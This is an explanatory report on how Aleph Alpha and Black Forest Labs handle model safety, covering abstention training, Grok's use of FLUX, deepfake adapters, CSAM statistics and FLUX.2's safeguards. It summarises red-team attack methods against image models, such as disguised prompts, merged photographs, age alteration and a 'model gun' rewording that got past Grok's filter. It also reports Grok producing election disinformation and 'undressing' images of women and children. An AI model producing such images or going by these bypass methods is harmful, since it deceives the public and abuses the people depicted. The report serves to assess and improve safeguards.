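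In this method, computer programs play a game with three roles during training. Arthur answers the question or abstains. Merlin selects evidence meant to lead Arthur to the correct answer, while Morgana selects evidence meant to lead Arthur to a wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them chose the evidence.

In a made-up case, a resident asks what a parking permit costs. If Merlin passes on the sentence "The annual fee for a resident's permit is 30 euros," Arthur should answer "30 euros". If Morgana passes on a sentence from the same web page, "The annual fee for a visitor's permit is 45 euros," Arthur should abstain, because this sentence is about a different permit. If Arthur answers "45 euros", Morgana wins the round, and training adjusts Arthur to be less easily fooled. If Arthur abstains when given Merlin's sentence, training adjusts Arthur to answer in such cases.

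The game is scored on two measures. Completeness is how often Merlin gets Arthur to the correct answer. Soundness is how often Arthur avoids a wrong answer when Morgana chooses the evidence, and abstaining counts as avoiding one. It is easy to score well on only one of them. An Arthur that always abstains has perfect soundness but is useless, and one that always guesses may have high completeness but is easily misled by Morgana. Suppose Arthur answers 90 of 100 questions correctly with Merlin's evidence and 4 of 100 wrongly with Morgana's. Completeness is then 90% and soundness 96%, and Arthur can reach both scores only by using the content of the evidence.

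Wäldchen and colleagues turned this intuition into a mathematical guarantee in 2024, for the simpler task of sorting items into two classes. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on their work, restates the guarantee: if even the best possible Morgana can almost never mislead Arthur, and Merlin almost always convinces him, then the evidence Merlin selects almost always determines the right class. This is a stronger assurance than AtMan gives, because AtMan looks for the evidence after the model has answered, whereas Merlin-Arthur training makes the answer depend on the evidence.

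The guarantee is weaker in practice because no program can search through every possible piece of misleading evidence. The real Morgana is therefore weaker than the ideal one, and Arthur's soundness may only reflect a poor opponent. Merlin may also be able to score well on both measures by using features that are equally common in both classes and so reveal nothing on their own. The asymmetric feature correlation measures how bad this can get, and the guarantee is informative only when that correlation is small. A chatbot's free-text answers are also very different from a choice between two classes.

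A ministry therefore cannot use the theory to predict how often Kolibri will invent a fee. That rate has to be measured. Since a model can always reduce its wrong answers by abstaining more, the ministry would want to know both how often Kolibri answers when the documents don't contain the answer and how often it abstains when they do.

The refusals that Aleph Alpha warned customers about in 2024 as "shutdown behavior" serve a different purpose from the abstentions it later trained into Kolibri. A refusal depends on whether the request is harmful, while an abstention depends on whether there is enough evidence for an answer. If someone gives Kolibri a document that explains how to break into a computer system and asks for the steps in order, the document contains all the evidence needed, so abstention training would not prevent it from answering.

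### Kolibri's training data and documentation

Aleph Alpha also had to consider how other companies' models might affect Kolibri. Kumar explains that Aleph Alpha used Google's Gemma 4 to rephrase English web text and Mistral-NeMo to rephrase German text. It used Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model from Alibaba, to label data for the quality filters. A labelling model can do harm even if it writes none of the training text. For instance, if it marked down articles that criticise the Chinese government, the filters would remove them from Kolibri's training data.

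After measuring political bias in Chinese open models, Aleph Alpha filtered Kolibri's training data for this kind of bias. This is a sensible precaution for a model meant for public administration, and many developers would not have thought of it. However, this filtering mainly removes slanted text and can't easily restore good text that an earlier filter dropped.

The company released Kolibri with a model card and a 189-page technical report, which is far more scientific documentation than the model card alone that came with Pharia-1. Buyers also need more from the safety evaluation now. Pharia-1's weak mathematics was some reassurance, but Kolibri is strong at both mathematics and programming, and can call other software. At a minimum, buyers should ask for the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer, a test Aleph Alpha already ran in 2024. Given Kolibri's programming ability,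 the company should also test whether it gives real help with a cyberattack.

### What outsiders have checked

The European Open Source AI Index, an outside assessment of how open AI models are, found that Pharia-1's model card documents the model's risks and limitations reasonably well. It rated the account of the training process and computing resources above average, but found no scientific paper and no datasheet, which would describe the training data in detail. The index did not test how the model behaves. Aleph Alpha itself produced the unsafe-answer rates above and the AtMan results, although anyone can repeat AtMan's text experiments because they used GPT-J, a public model.

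Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose, included Luminous. Dingemanse could not locate the model itself and presumed that Stanford had relied on the documentation on Aleph Alpha's website. A company that describes its models' risks is easier to hold to account, but outsiders need to be able to run a model to find out whether it produces racist text.

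### Who monitors the model once a customer has it?

Aleph Alpha leaves most safety measures to the customer. When an organisation runs Pharia-1 on its own machines, Aleph Alpha supplies the weights and software but does not see how they are used. It states in the model card that its models contain no content filters and that customers must add whatever rules their application needs. It advises customers to check outputs, keep logs, tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and avoid using the models unsupervised where the stakes are high. It also offers to help with further fine-tuning.

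This division of labour is reasonable when the customer is competent. The customer knows what the system is for, who uses it and what harm a mistake would do, while Aleph Alpha knows none of this in detail. A city that runs a chatbot for residents can check a sample of its answers every week, and Aleph Alpha couldn't do that as well. But many organisations buy a finished product precisely because they lack the staff for such checks, which nobody else will do for them.

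Aleph Alpha could have kept more control over the models it hosts itself, because users' requests pass through its computers, but it chose not to. In its *Overview* of Pharia-1, the company promises not to log what users type or train on it. The model card adds that the company does not inspect requests, although it reviews possible violations and may close accounts, demand the removal of published content or sue for damages. Without logs, it probably learns of violations from complaints or published output, so it is unlikely to notice someone who privately uses the model to draft threatening letters. It is also less likely than a developer with logs to notice patterns of misuse across customers and correct the next model accordingly.

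Flaws in Aleph Alpha's older models can last a long time because the company does not withdraw officially released versions when a newer one appears. Customers can therefore keep using a model they have tested and approved, even if it has a known weakness. The company also cannot repair copies on customers' own servers, so each organisation has to install any corrected version itself.

Aleph Alpha also gave up some legal control over how Kolibri is used by releasing it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not list any forbidden uses. A person who downloads Kolibri to write fraudulent emails is probably not breaching any agreement with Aleph Alpha, though they may well be breaking criminal law.

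## How have Black Forest Labs' image models been misused?

There is good evidence of two kinds of misuse. In 2024, people used FLUX through Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make misleading and offensive pictures of public figures. Others altered the downloadable version to depict particular people, nearly all of them women and apparently without their consent. The evidence that FLUX has been used to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is much weaker, because the published counts do not identify which image generator produced the material.

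### Stable Diffusion and its abuse

People abused open image models before FLUX existed, and that abuse began with the founders' earlier work. Rombach, Esser and Blattmann had worked on latent diffusion, which generates images in compressed form. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in Black Forest Labs, describes this work as the foundation of Stable Diffusion. From 2022, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it without supervision.

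People were sharing versions that depicted celebrities by November 2022. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, dates the first such model on a popular model-sharing site to that month, when the site opened. It also cites an estimate that the number of sexually explicit deepfakes rose by 87% from 2022 to 2023. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to have it removed, started monitoring AI in early 2023, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). By August 2024, Black Forest Labs had good reason to expect that people would try to misuse FLUX.1 in the same ways.

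### FLUX.1 in Grok

Black Forest Labs launched on 1 August 2024. Twelve days later, xAI released a version of Grok that could generate images for paying users of Musk's social network X. In the announcement, quoted in heise online's *xAI releases Grok-2 with controversial image generation*, xAI said it was collaborating with Black Forest Labs and "experimenting with their Flux.1 model".

Within a day or so, users had made pictures of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris flying a plane into the World Trade Center, and of Harris and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in lingerie, according to SiliconANGLE's *X slammed for lack of guardrails on Grok image generation* (2024). The first was obviously fake, but other pictures could more easily deceive people. NPR's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* (2024) describes how reporters got Grok to produce what looked like security camera footage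 of people stuffing ballots into drop boxes, a scene from a false story about the 2020 US election. ChatGPT refused the same request. Grok also produced close likenesses of characters from copyrighted films.

Two organisations tested Grok more systematically. *Grok AI's New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader* (Brewster and Rubinson, 2024) reports a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news stories. NewsGuard gave three image generators the same 20 prompts, each based on a false story. Grok produced a picture that could help spread the story in 16 cases, Midjourney in 9 and OpenAI's DALL-E in 2, according to NewsGuard's Italian edition. The English version understates the result by describing Grok as at least 35 percent more likely than its rivals to do this. Grok was 35 percentage points above Midjourney, which made it 78 percent more likely than Midjourney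 to produce such a picture. In a separate test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, Grok rejected none of 60 prompts about the coming presidential election, according to The Independent's *X's AI tool Grok lacks effective guardrails preventing election disinformation*.

These tests measured what Grok would produce, not whether the pictures fooled anyone. NPR noticed garbled text and unnatural lighting, and Grok had trouble rendering Harris's face. Some pictures were plainly satire. Tiffany Li, a law professor, said in *This tiny startup is helping Musk's Grok with image generation* (Metz, 2024) that the spread of false information was a problem but that American law protects parody of public leaders.

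### Who set Grok's filters?

Neither X nor Black Forest Labs explained who was responsible for Grok's limits, and neither answered questions from NPR or from Metz, who was writing for Bloomberg. TechPlugged's *Musk's New Grok Upgrade Lets X Users Generate Unrestricted AI Images* reports that Musk, when asked why xAI used FLUX without adding content filters, said that xAI's own image generator was a few months away and that FLUX seemed "a good intermediate step for people to have some fun." His reply did not explain the lack of filters.

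Grok refused some requests with written replies, one of which cited a policy against graphic violence. FLUX produces only pictures, so those refusals must have come from the software around it. In *Elon Musk touts uncensored AI images on X's chatbot*, Goldman (2024) reports asking Grok for a nude picture of Taylor Swift and receiving a clothed one described as "Taylor Swift in a professional setting", which suggests that the chatbot had rewritten the request before passing it to FLUX.

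The limits also changed from day to day. One Wednesday, X users posted nude images that NPR could not reproduce the next day. By Friday, Grok had stopped making pictures of people holding guns, though NPR got around this by asking for a "model gun". Retraining a model usually takes longer than that, so somebody was probably adjusting a filter. NPR thought either xAI or Black Forest Labs could have done it. If xAI was sending requests to Black Forest Labs' servers, both companies could have filtered them, but if xAI ran the model itself, only xAI could.

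xAI most likely decided how permissive Grok would be. The best evidence is that little else changed when xAI replaced FLUX with its own model, Aurora, which seemed to have as few guardrails as the rest of Grok, according to heise online's *xAI integrates new image generator Aurora into Grok*. But Black Forest Labs also played a part. Axios' *Musk's Grok bot generates AI images with few limits* (2024) judged that the company appeared to have built FLUX with few of the guardrails its competitors used. Stronger guardrails in the model would have made some of these pictures harder to produce, whatever xAI wanted.

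Black Forest Labs' terms forbade users to present a generated picture as a photograph of a real event, but this relies on users to prevent the deception. In its launch announcement, the company had said making its models widely available would "educate the public and enhance trust". Anjney Midha, an investor and member of the company's board, publicly contrasted Grok's pictures with those of Google's Gemini, according to From the New World, which published an advocacy group's defence of Grok. Critics had attacked Gemini earlier that year for historically inaccurate pictures, so he probably meant the comparison as praise for FLUX.

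FLUX generated Grok's images for about four months. The image generator Aurora appeared in Grok's menu on the weekend of 7 December 2024, but by Sunday afternoon FLUX had replaced it again, according to Engadget's *Grok's new 'Aurora' image generator is back* (2024). xAI formally announced Aurora on 9 December in *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024), promising it to all users within a week. Aurora is a separate model that predicts an image token by token, as a language model does with text, whereas FLUX starts from noise.

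### The "undressing" scandal of 2026

FLUX does not appear to have been involved in Grok's much larger scandal a year later. By then, xAI had been using its own image model for more than a year. In early January 2026, X users were asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok was posting the results publicly. *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites an estimate of about 6,700 such images an hour.

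Salvaggio traces the scandal to decisions xAI made, without naming the model involved or mentioning FLUX. For example, xAI told Grok in its published system prompt (the standing text a chatbot receives with each request) that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. xAI could also have used image recognition to block the pictures, but only hid some of them behind a warning.

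On 9 January xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers (Fortune, 2026). This was an odd remedy, because only paying users could make the August 2024 pictures. The company later announced a technical block on edits that put real people in bikinis or lingerie, according to heise online's *xAI and X respond to Grok criticism*.

### Altered models that depict real people

Grok's filters did not apply to downloaded copies of FLUX. The best evidence on how people have altered these copies comes from the Oxford study. Hawkins and colleagues counted altered models in two ways, and only the second count separates FLUX from other image generators.

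For the first count, they collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on one large model-sharing site up to December 2024. They found 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Four fifths were adapters, small add-on files that change what a model produces. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted a woman, one depicted a man and two depicted groups. Some of the people were not widely known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The models came from 2,804 accounts. A few of these were very active, and one had posted 975 models.

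These totals cover every image generator that people had altered since November 2022, so attributing them to FLUX would be wrong. FLUX existed for only the last five months of that period. Users uploaded almost 2,400 of the models in December 2024. If no other month was busier, at most about 12,000 of the 34,439 models appeared after FLUX's release, and many of those would have been for other generators.

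For the second count, the researchers searched two sites for altered models with "Flux", "Stable Diffusion" or "SD" in the name. They left out those with very few downloads and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand.

| | FLUX | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Altered models examined | 4,358 | 10,991 |
| Made to depict a real person | 1,271 (29%) | 810 (7%) |
| Share of these depicting women | 97% | 95% |
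| Downloads of these on the larger host | 721,705 | 759,049 |

The figures in the FLUX column can fairly be attributed to FLUX. In five months, deepfake adapters for FLUX were downloaded from that site nearly as often as the Stable Diffusion ones in the sample, some of which had been available for much longer. The FLUX deepfake adapters made up about a fifth of all downloads of the FLUX adapters examined. The problem was also growing, since 44.3% of the FLUX adapters uploaded in December 2024 depicted a real person.

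The comparison between the columns is less reliable. The sample includes only models with the generator's name in their own, and people altering Stable Diffusion in 2023, when it had fewer rivals, may not have bothered to include it. The true number of Stable Diffusion deepfake models is probably much higher than 810, so the figures are not enough to conclude that FLUX had overtaken Stable Diffusion as a tool for making deepfakes.

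The study also cannot show how many of these models people used for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any pictures. They identified 130 FLUX models that portrayed women known for adult films or similar work, about 10% of the FLUX models depicting real people. The others carried no such label, but uploaders who wanted to stay within a site's rules had good reason to leave it off. In the larger collection, 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy". During the study, Hawkins also worked for Google DeepMind, which develops a competing closed image generator. The paper discloses this. It does not change the counts, but readers may want to consider it when weighing the recommendations to open-model developers.

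Both sites had rules that should have limited the problem. One forbade content published without the consent of the people represented, but still hosted almost 200 of the models in the sample. The other banned suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly ban models that could make them. It did enforce its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no models there designed to produce such images. Hosting sites can evidently do much to restrict altered models when they choose to, though they cannot control copies that people share privately.

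### Synthetic child sexual abuse material

Black Forest Labs joined the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity, in March 2025 (IWF, 2025). IWF analysts identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in the year before (IWF, *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026).

Videos account for the increase. IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026) reports 3,440 AI videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, gives a slightly later count of 3,443 and says 65% of them fell into the most severe category in UK law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI. If the IWF counted both years the same way, still images fell from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. Black Forest Labs' models made only still images in 2025, so FLUX cannot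 have generated the videos directly.

The fall did not last. In October 2026 the IWF reported finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, with girls appearing in them most often. In the same six months, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed to be fake, up from 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

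None of these figures is broken down by model, so the share of the material that came from FLUX is unknown. They also count only what analysts found or children reported, which may be a small part of what exists. The Oxford study cannot supply the missing data because it covered only public sites, and offenders usually share such material in more restricted places.

### Does one more open model make things worse?

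Open-model developers' standard reply to evidence like this is that people could already do these things with other models. On this view, a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway. Suppose 1,000 people use a new model to make NCII, and 900 of them would otherwise have used an older one. The release then adds the harm done by the other 100, plus any extra harm the 900 do because the new model is better.

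Black Forest Labs used this reasoning when it decided to release FLUX.2. It had its outside testers run the same attacks on open models from other companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and reported that those models were much easier to misuse. If that is right, someone determined to make NCII has easier options than FLUX, and withholding FLUX would mostly hurt people with legitimate uses for it. Goldman similarly said of Grok in 2024 that other free tools could make the same pictures. But she thought X was different because of its enormous reach, which is also a marginal effect.

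The argument is strongest if abusers regard open models as interchangeable, but the Oxford data suggest that they did not. The number of new "Celebrity" models each month jumped in August 2024, when FLUX.1 was released. If FLUX.1 had only replaced Stable Diffusion, that number should have stayed on its earlier path. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the jump to better pictures and the lower cost of adapting the model. The timing does not prove that FLUX.1 caused the jump, and more uploads need not mean more victims, but this is the most direct evidence available, and it indicates that FLUX.1 added to the problem.

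Better pictures matter because a convincing fake is harder for the victim to disown. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that its analysts used to recognise many AI-generated images by an overly polished look, but found in 2025 that this no longer applied. Black Forest Labs says that its models are the most capable open image generators. If so, it is hard to argue that they add no risk beyond that of other open models. The company could answer that FLUX's advantage does not extend to the images it has been trained not to make. That answer depends on the training still working after someone alters the model, which the outside testers did not measure.

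Easier editing may matter even more, because it changes who the victims are. Making an adapter takes some skill and a collection of photographs, which makes famous people easier targets. Newer FLUX models can edit an existing photograph, so if the safeguards fail, someone could use them to make a sexual deepfake of a classmate or a colleague. Such deepfakes were already common before those models came out. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had some experience of one.

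Hardware requirements have been a modest barrier to misuse, and they are falling. FLUX 3 Image Klein runs on consumer graphics cards and, according to Move the Needle, has 5.6 billion parameters, about a sixth as many as FLUX.2 [dev]. A determined abuser would have found a suitable machine anyway, so the change affects people who would misuse a model on impulse but would not have bought new equipment or paid for an online service to do it.

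Marginal risk also has a weakness as a standard for a whole industry, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. FLUX.1 is now one of the free alternatives that make a newer model look less dangerous. Even if ten developers each showed that their model added little risk, the ten releases together could add a great deal.

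## How does Black Forest Labs try to prevent misuse, and does it work?

Black Forest Labs filters its training data, trains its models not to produce certain images, pays outsiders to try to break the models' safeguards before release, and requires many users to run filters. These measures probably make FLUX.2 harder to misuse than most other open image models, as long as nobody alters it. The company has published its failure rates only in relative terms, so we don't know how often the model still produces forbidden images. It also does not appear to have published any test of whether the safeguards still work when someone adds an adapter, the usual tool for making FLUX depict a particular person.

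The company's fullest documentation is for FLUX.2 [dev], an image generation and editing model it released in November 2025. The model card, which Unsloth's *FLUX.2-dev* reproduces alongside a copy of the weights, describes a series of safeguards, starting with the training data.

### Filtering the training data

Before pre-training, Black Forest Labs removed several categories of sexual images, along with known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It finds known CSAM using a list of hashes that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) makes available to its members. A hash is a short code computed from an image that can be used to identify it. The developer computes the hash of each picture in its collection and deletes any picture whose hash is on the list, so nobody at the company has to look at the pictures. According to the IWF, the list had more than 2.7 million hashes when Black Forest Labs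 joined in March 2025.

The list covers only images that someone has already found and catalogued, so catching new photographs and newly generated fakes is left to the filters for sexual content, which judge a picture by what it shows. Even very good filters miss many images in a dataset this large. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) puts the training data for the later FLUX 3 at more than a billion images. If 1% of a billion images were sexual and the filters caught 99% of those, 100,000 would remain. These percentages are illustrative, since the company does not give its own.

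Filtering has improved since the first generation of FLUX. *FLUX.1-Krea-dev* is the model card for a text-to-image model that Black Forest Labs made with another startup, Krea. For that model, the company used the IWF's help only on the post-training data, the smaller collection used for fine-tuning, probably because the model builds on FLUX.1 [dev], which the company had trained before it joined the IWF. With FLUX.2, the company moved the check to the pre-training data, from which a model learns most of what it knows.

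Outsiders can't verify any of this. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* (2026) reports that FLUX.2 [dev] has no public datasheet, training code or list of data sources.

### Suppressing concepts by fine-tuning

After pre-training, Black Forest Labs fine-tuned the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts. It did this to try to stop the model from producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) from text prompts or uploaded photographs.

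The company does not describe its method in the model card, but one common approach uses the original model as a teacher. The trainers give the original model a noisy image z at noise level t and a harmless prompt, such as "a person in a coat", and record the direction v that it predicts. They then train a copy to predict the same direction when given a forbidden prompt, such as "a naked person", by minimising ‖v_new(z, t, forbidden prompt) − v_old(z, t, harmless prompt)‖². If this works, the new model draws someone in a coat when given the forbidden prompt.

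Suppression's large advantage over a filter is that it's part of the weights, so someone who runs the model at home gets it whether they want it or not. Adam Chen, who heads the company's legal team, said in a16z's *Open Models, Measurable Safeguards* that the company tries to deal with CSAM and NCII in the model itself and not just "paper over it" with moderation.

Misuse is hard to prevent because harmful and useful abilities overlap, as Ben Brooks, who leads public policy at Black Forest Labs, said in the same interview. An online clothes shop wants a model that can change what a person in a photograph is wearing, and a swimwear shop wants one that can show a lot of skin. If the company suppresses these abilities too much, it will lose these customers, but if it suppresses them too little, people could use the model to create fake nude images of others.

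### Testing by outsiders

Black Forest Labs then paid the outside firm Cinder to attack the model. For FLUX.2 [dev], the testers used text alone, text with one uploaded picture, and text with several. They asked for forbidden images both openly and in disguise, combined requests for features that were harmless individually but together produced a forbidden image, and asked for look-alikes of things they could not name. They also tried to make a person in a photograph look younger, combine several people into one figure, and merge separate pictures into a sexual scene. Attacks that combine pictures are particularly hard to filter because each upload can look harmless on its own.

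Human reviewers judged the results. For potential CSAM, they considered apparent age, nudity anywhere in the frame, and other sexual or abusive features. They also noted how the model had avoided producing a forbidden image, for example by ignoring the prompt, cropping the image or obscuring part of it. These notes helped the company adjust the fine-tuning.

Cinder tested versions of the model saved at early, intermediate and final stages of training. After the early tests, Black Forest Labs fine-tuned the model further to fix the problems the testers had found. The final round for FLUX.2 [dev] used about 2,800 prompts and included a comparison with other companies' open models.

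The two model cards differ in several other ways:

| | FLUX.1 Krea [dev] | FLUX.2 [dev] |
|---|---|---|
| IWF's help used on | Post-training data | Pre-training data |
| Outside attacks | Text only | Text, one picture, several pictures |
| Comparison with rival models | By the company | By outside testers |
| Number of prompts | Not given | About 2,800 in the final round |
| Watermarks and provenance data | Not mentioned | Example code and links |
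| Takedown requests | Not mentioned | Sent to websites and businesses |

The change is slightly smaller than it looks in the table. The Krea model generates pictures only from text, so its testers had no reason to upload photographs. Outside testers did try both kinds of attack on FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], an earlier model that could edit pictures, according to the model card reproduced by NVIDIA.

Black Forest Labs credited both FLUX.1 models with "very high resilience" and FLUX.2 [dev] with "high resilience". FLUX.2 [dev] may have done slightly worse because it can do more, or the company may have described its results more cautiously. Without failure rates, readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

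### The Cinder results

In February 2026, three months after releasing FLUX.2 [dev], Black Forest Labs published evaluation results for all five open-weight FLUX.2 models. These were [dev] and four smaller [klein] models with 4 or 9 billion parameters. The evaluation covered both child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), used about 3,800 prompts, and relied on human labelling throughout.

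The company reported that its models had less than a tenth as many failures as other popular open-weight models, and that its fine-tuning had reduced failures by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier checkpoints. The [klein] models, which it expects people to run at home most often, failed least.

If an early checkpoint produced forbidden images for 100 of the prompts, a 98% reduction would leave 2 failures and a 77% reduction would leave 23. Both are big improvements, but the second model would still fail more than eleven times as often as the first. The company does not say which of its models had the largest and smallest reductions.

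More seriously, neither finding includes an absolute failure rate. The company's chart shows each model's failures relative to the worst performer, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, but doesn't give Hunyuan's rate. If rival models failed on 60% of the 3,800 prompts, a model with a tenth as many failures would fail on 6%, or 228 prompts, whereas if the rivals failed on 5%, it would fail on 0.5%, or 19. The company could truthfully report a tenfold difference in either case, but a parent or regulator would feel very differently about the two models.

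Even the lower rate would not stop a patient user. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. That many requests ought to attract attention on a hosted service, but nobody would see them on a home computer, where they would take half an hour at nine seconds per picture. Real attempts are not independent, and someone who learns from each failure would probably do better.

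Black Forest Labs also does not say how many of the evaluation's roughly 3,800 prompts each model received, which makes the total less informative. If a model received 300 and never failed, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials.

The comparison with the rival models was not entirely fair either. Black Forest Labs had fine-tuned its models in response to Cinder's earlier attacks, a chance the other developers did not have, so FLUX.2 had an advantage if the final prompts resembled the earlier ones. The tests also differed, since models that could not edit pictures received only the text prompts. And a model can avoid failing because it is less capable. The labellers counted a picture as potential NCII partly on whether the person was identifiable, so a small model that draws celebrities badly would pass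 some tests because the likeness was poor. This might explain part of the good result for the [klein] models, but not their results on attacks that supply a photograph of the victim.

Black Forest Labs commissioned the evaluation, told Cinder to include the competitors and published the results itself, so it had an interest in the outcome. The results are still useful evidence, because a tenfold gap is too large for the flaws above to explain easily. Few developers of open image models have published even this much. FLUX.2 as downloaded is very likely safer than its main open rivals. The company could settle most of the remaining doubts by publishing a table of failure counts, which would not help attackers.

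### What happens when someone alters the model?

Cinder's evaluation did not measure what happens after someone fine-tunes FLUX.2 or adds an adapter. Black Forest Labs acknowledges this and plausibly predicts that its safeguards will be harder to get around than those of other models, because an attacker would need more expertise, data and computing power. Brooks agreed in the a16z interview that people with enough of all three can start to undo safeguards.

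The number of pictures needed to undo a safeguard probably depends on the safeguard. If filtering kept the model from ever learning what something looks like, an adapter has to teach it from scratch, which takes more pictures. Fine-tuning to suppress a concept may only have taught the model to avoid something it can still draw, so reversing it could take far fewer. Data filters are therefore likely to last longer than concept suppression, which produced the 77 to 98 percent reduction.

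Black Forest Labs counts on the cost of computing as a barrier to attackers, but its commercial plans work against this prediction because it is also trying hard to make its models cheap to adapt. Its *FLUX.2-klein-base-4B* describes one of the company's smallest models as ideal for training LoRA adapters.

A test for NCII would not be hard to design. Testers could fine-tune FLUX.2 and its rivals on lawful pictures of consenting adults and count how many pictures each model needs before it produces nudity again. CSAM is harder to test for because producing it is a crime, in most places even for researchers. A technique announced in July 2026 may help. According to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, it checks whether a model has the ability to produce CSAM without prompting it for illegal images.

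Until someone runs tests like these, the Cinder results apply mainly to people who download FLUX.2 and use it unmodified. The Oxford researchers counted more than 1,200 FLUX models altered to depict real people, which shows that many users do modify the models.

### The release decision and the two kinds of licence

After the final tests, Black Forest Labs approved FLUX.2 [dev] for open release and the related FLUX.2 [pro] for its hosted service. It does not say what failure rate would have led it to hold a model back. Doing better than rival models is a weak standard for release, because a developer can meet it without improving if its competitors are careless enough.

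Black Forest Labs released [dev] and the two 9-billion-parameter [klein] models under a non-commercial licence. The licence allows companies to test the models outside their live products, but forbids anyone from making money with the models, serving them to end users or using them to train a commercial model. Users may sell the pictures they make. Users must either use filters or have a person review the output, and Black Forest Labs may contact known users at random to check that they do.

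A business that wants to build FLUX.2 [dev] into a product has to buy a commercial licence. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) also require the business to use filters or review its output before distributing it. The business must report how much it uses the model, for example by the number of images, delete the model if Black Forest Labs tells it to, and cover legal claims that arise from its images. These terms should work reasonably well on companies that can be identified and have a reputation to protect, but they do little to stop the anonymous people most likely to make NCII, because those people won't buy a licence.

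The two 4-billion-parameter models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has much looser conditions. The company only encourages people who deploy them to use filters. In the model card for the 4B base model, it lists prohibited uses, including the exploitation of minors and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but adds that nothing in the card restricts the licence. The list is therefore closer to advice than to a contract, although much of what it prohibits is illegal anyway. The model's download page recorded 229,349 downloads in one month.

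There is a decent argument for this choice, since the [klein] models failed least in Cinder's tests and a stricter licence would not have stopped a determined abuser. But the company gave up a useful way to act against businesses. Black Forest Labs can demand the removal of an "undressing" app built on FLUX.2 [dev] for breach of the licence, but if the app runs on a 4B model, the company probably has to rely on criminal law or the host's rules.

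Even the stricter licence is easy to avoid reading. Black Forest Labs makes people accept its conditions before they can download FLUX.2 [dev] from its Hugging Face page, but Unsloth republished the same weights so that people could skip this step. Although the licence still applies to the copy, Black Forest Labs loses a chance to learn who has the model, which makes its random checks on "known" users less useful.

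### Filters

Black Forest Labs supplies FLUX.2 [dev] with filters that check prompts and finished pictures for sexual content and material that infringes intellectual property. On its hosted service, it also checks uploaded images and combines its own filters with others from Microsoft and Hive, a content moderation company. Developers can adjust some filters, such as the one for gore, to suit lawful uses like horror films.

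A filter can catch harmful pictures that the model produces. If a model failed on 4% of attacks and the filter missed 5% of harmful pictures, 0.2% of attacks would succeed, assuming the model's failures are no harder than other harmful pictures for the filter to recognise. In practice, an unusual drawing style or an odd crop might get past both.

Black Forest Labs reports that further tests with Cinder "suggested" that standard moderation can nearly eliminate the remaining failures, but it gives no figures. Missing figures are a common problem with child safety technology. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) says that platforms have relied on very few, opaque classifiers to recognise CSAM that is not yet on any list. It praises OpenAI for publishing an evaluation of its new classifier in November 2026. Black Forest Labs could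 publish evaluations of the filters it built itself and ask its suppliers for evaluations of the others.

People who run FLUX.2 [dev] at home can leave the filters off, so the filters mainly protect the hosted service and the products of responsible businesses.

### Watermarks, provenance data and takedowns

Some safeguards apply after the model generates a picture. The code for running FLUX.2 [dev] includes an example of a watermark hidden in the pixels, and the model's download page links to C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. On its hosted service, Black Forest Labs attaches a C2PA record to pictures itself. The record names the model's maker and carries a cryptographic signature tied to the contents of the picture, so software can detect if someone has forged the record or changed the picture.

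C2PA data is easy to lose because it is stored in the image file but not in the visible picture, so a screenshot doesn't preserve it. A watermark in the pixels can survive copying better, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can delete the code that adds it. Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026) prohibits removing either one, but this will deter few users other than businesses.

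Marks that identify an image as AI-generated are most useful against deception. A newspaper that receives a picture of a riot can check it for a mark, although a missing mark doesn't prove the picture is real. Marks do much less for a victim of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), who suffers even if everyone knows the picture is fake.

Black Forest Labs also looks for misuse after release, both on its own service and among people who build on its open models. It asks websites and businesses that misuse the models to stop or remove material. It may ban users of its hosted service who break its rules "intentionally and repeatedly". That standard sounds lenient for someone who makes sexual images of a colleague. The company has a reporting relationship with the IWF and with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects reports of CSAM.

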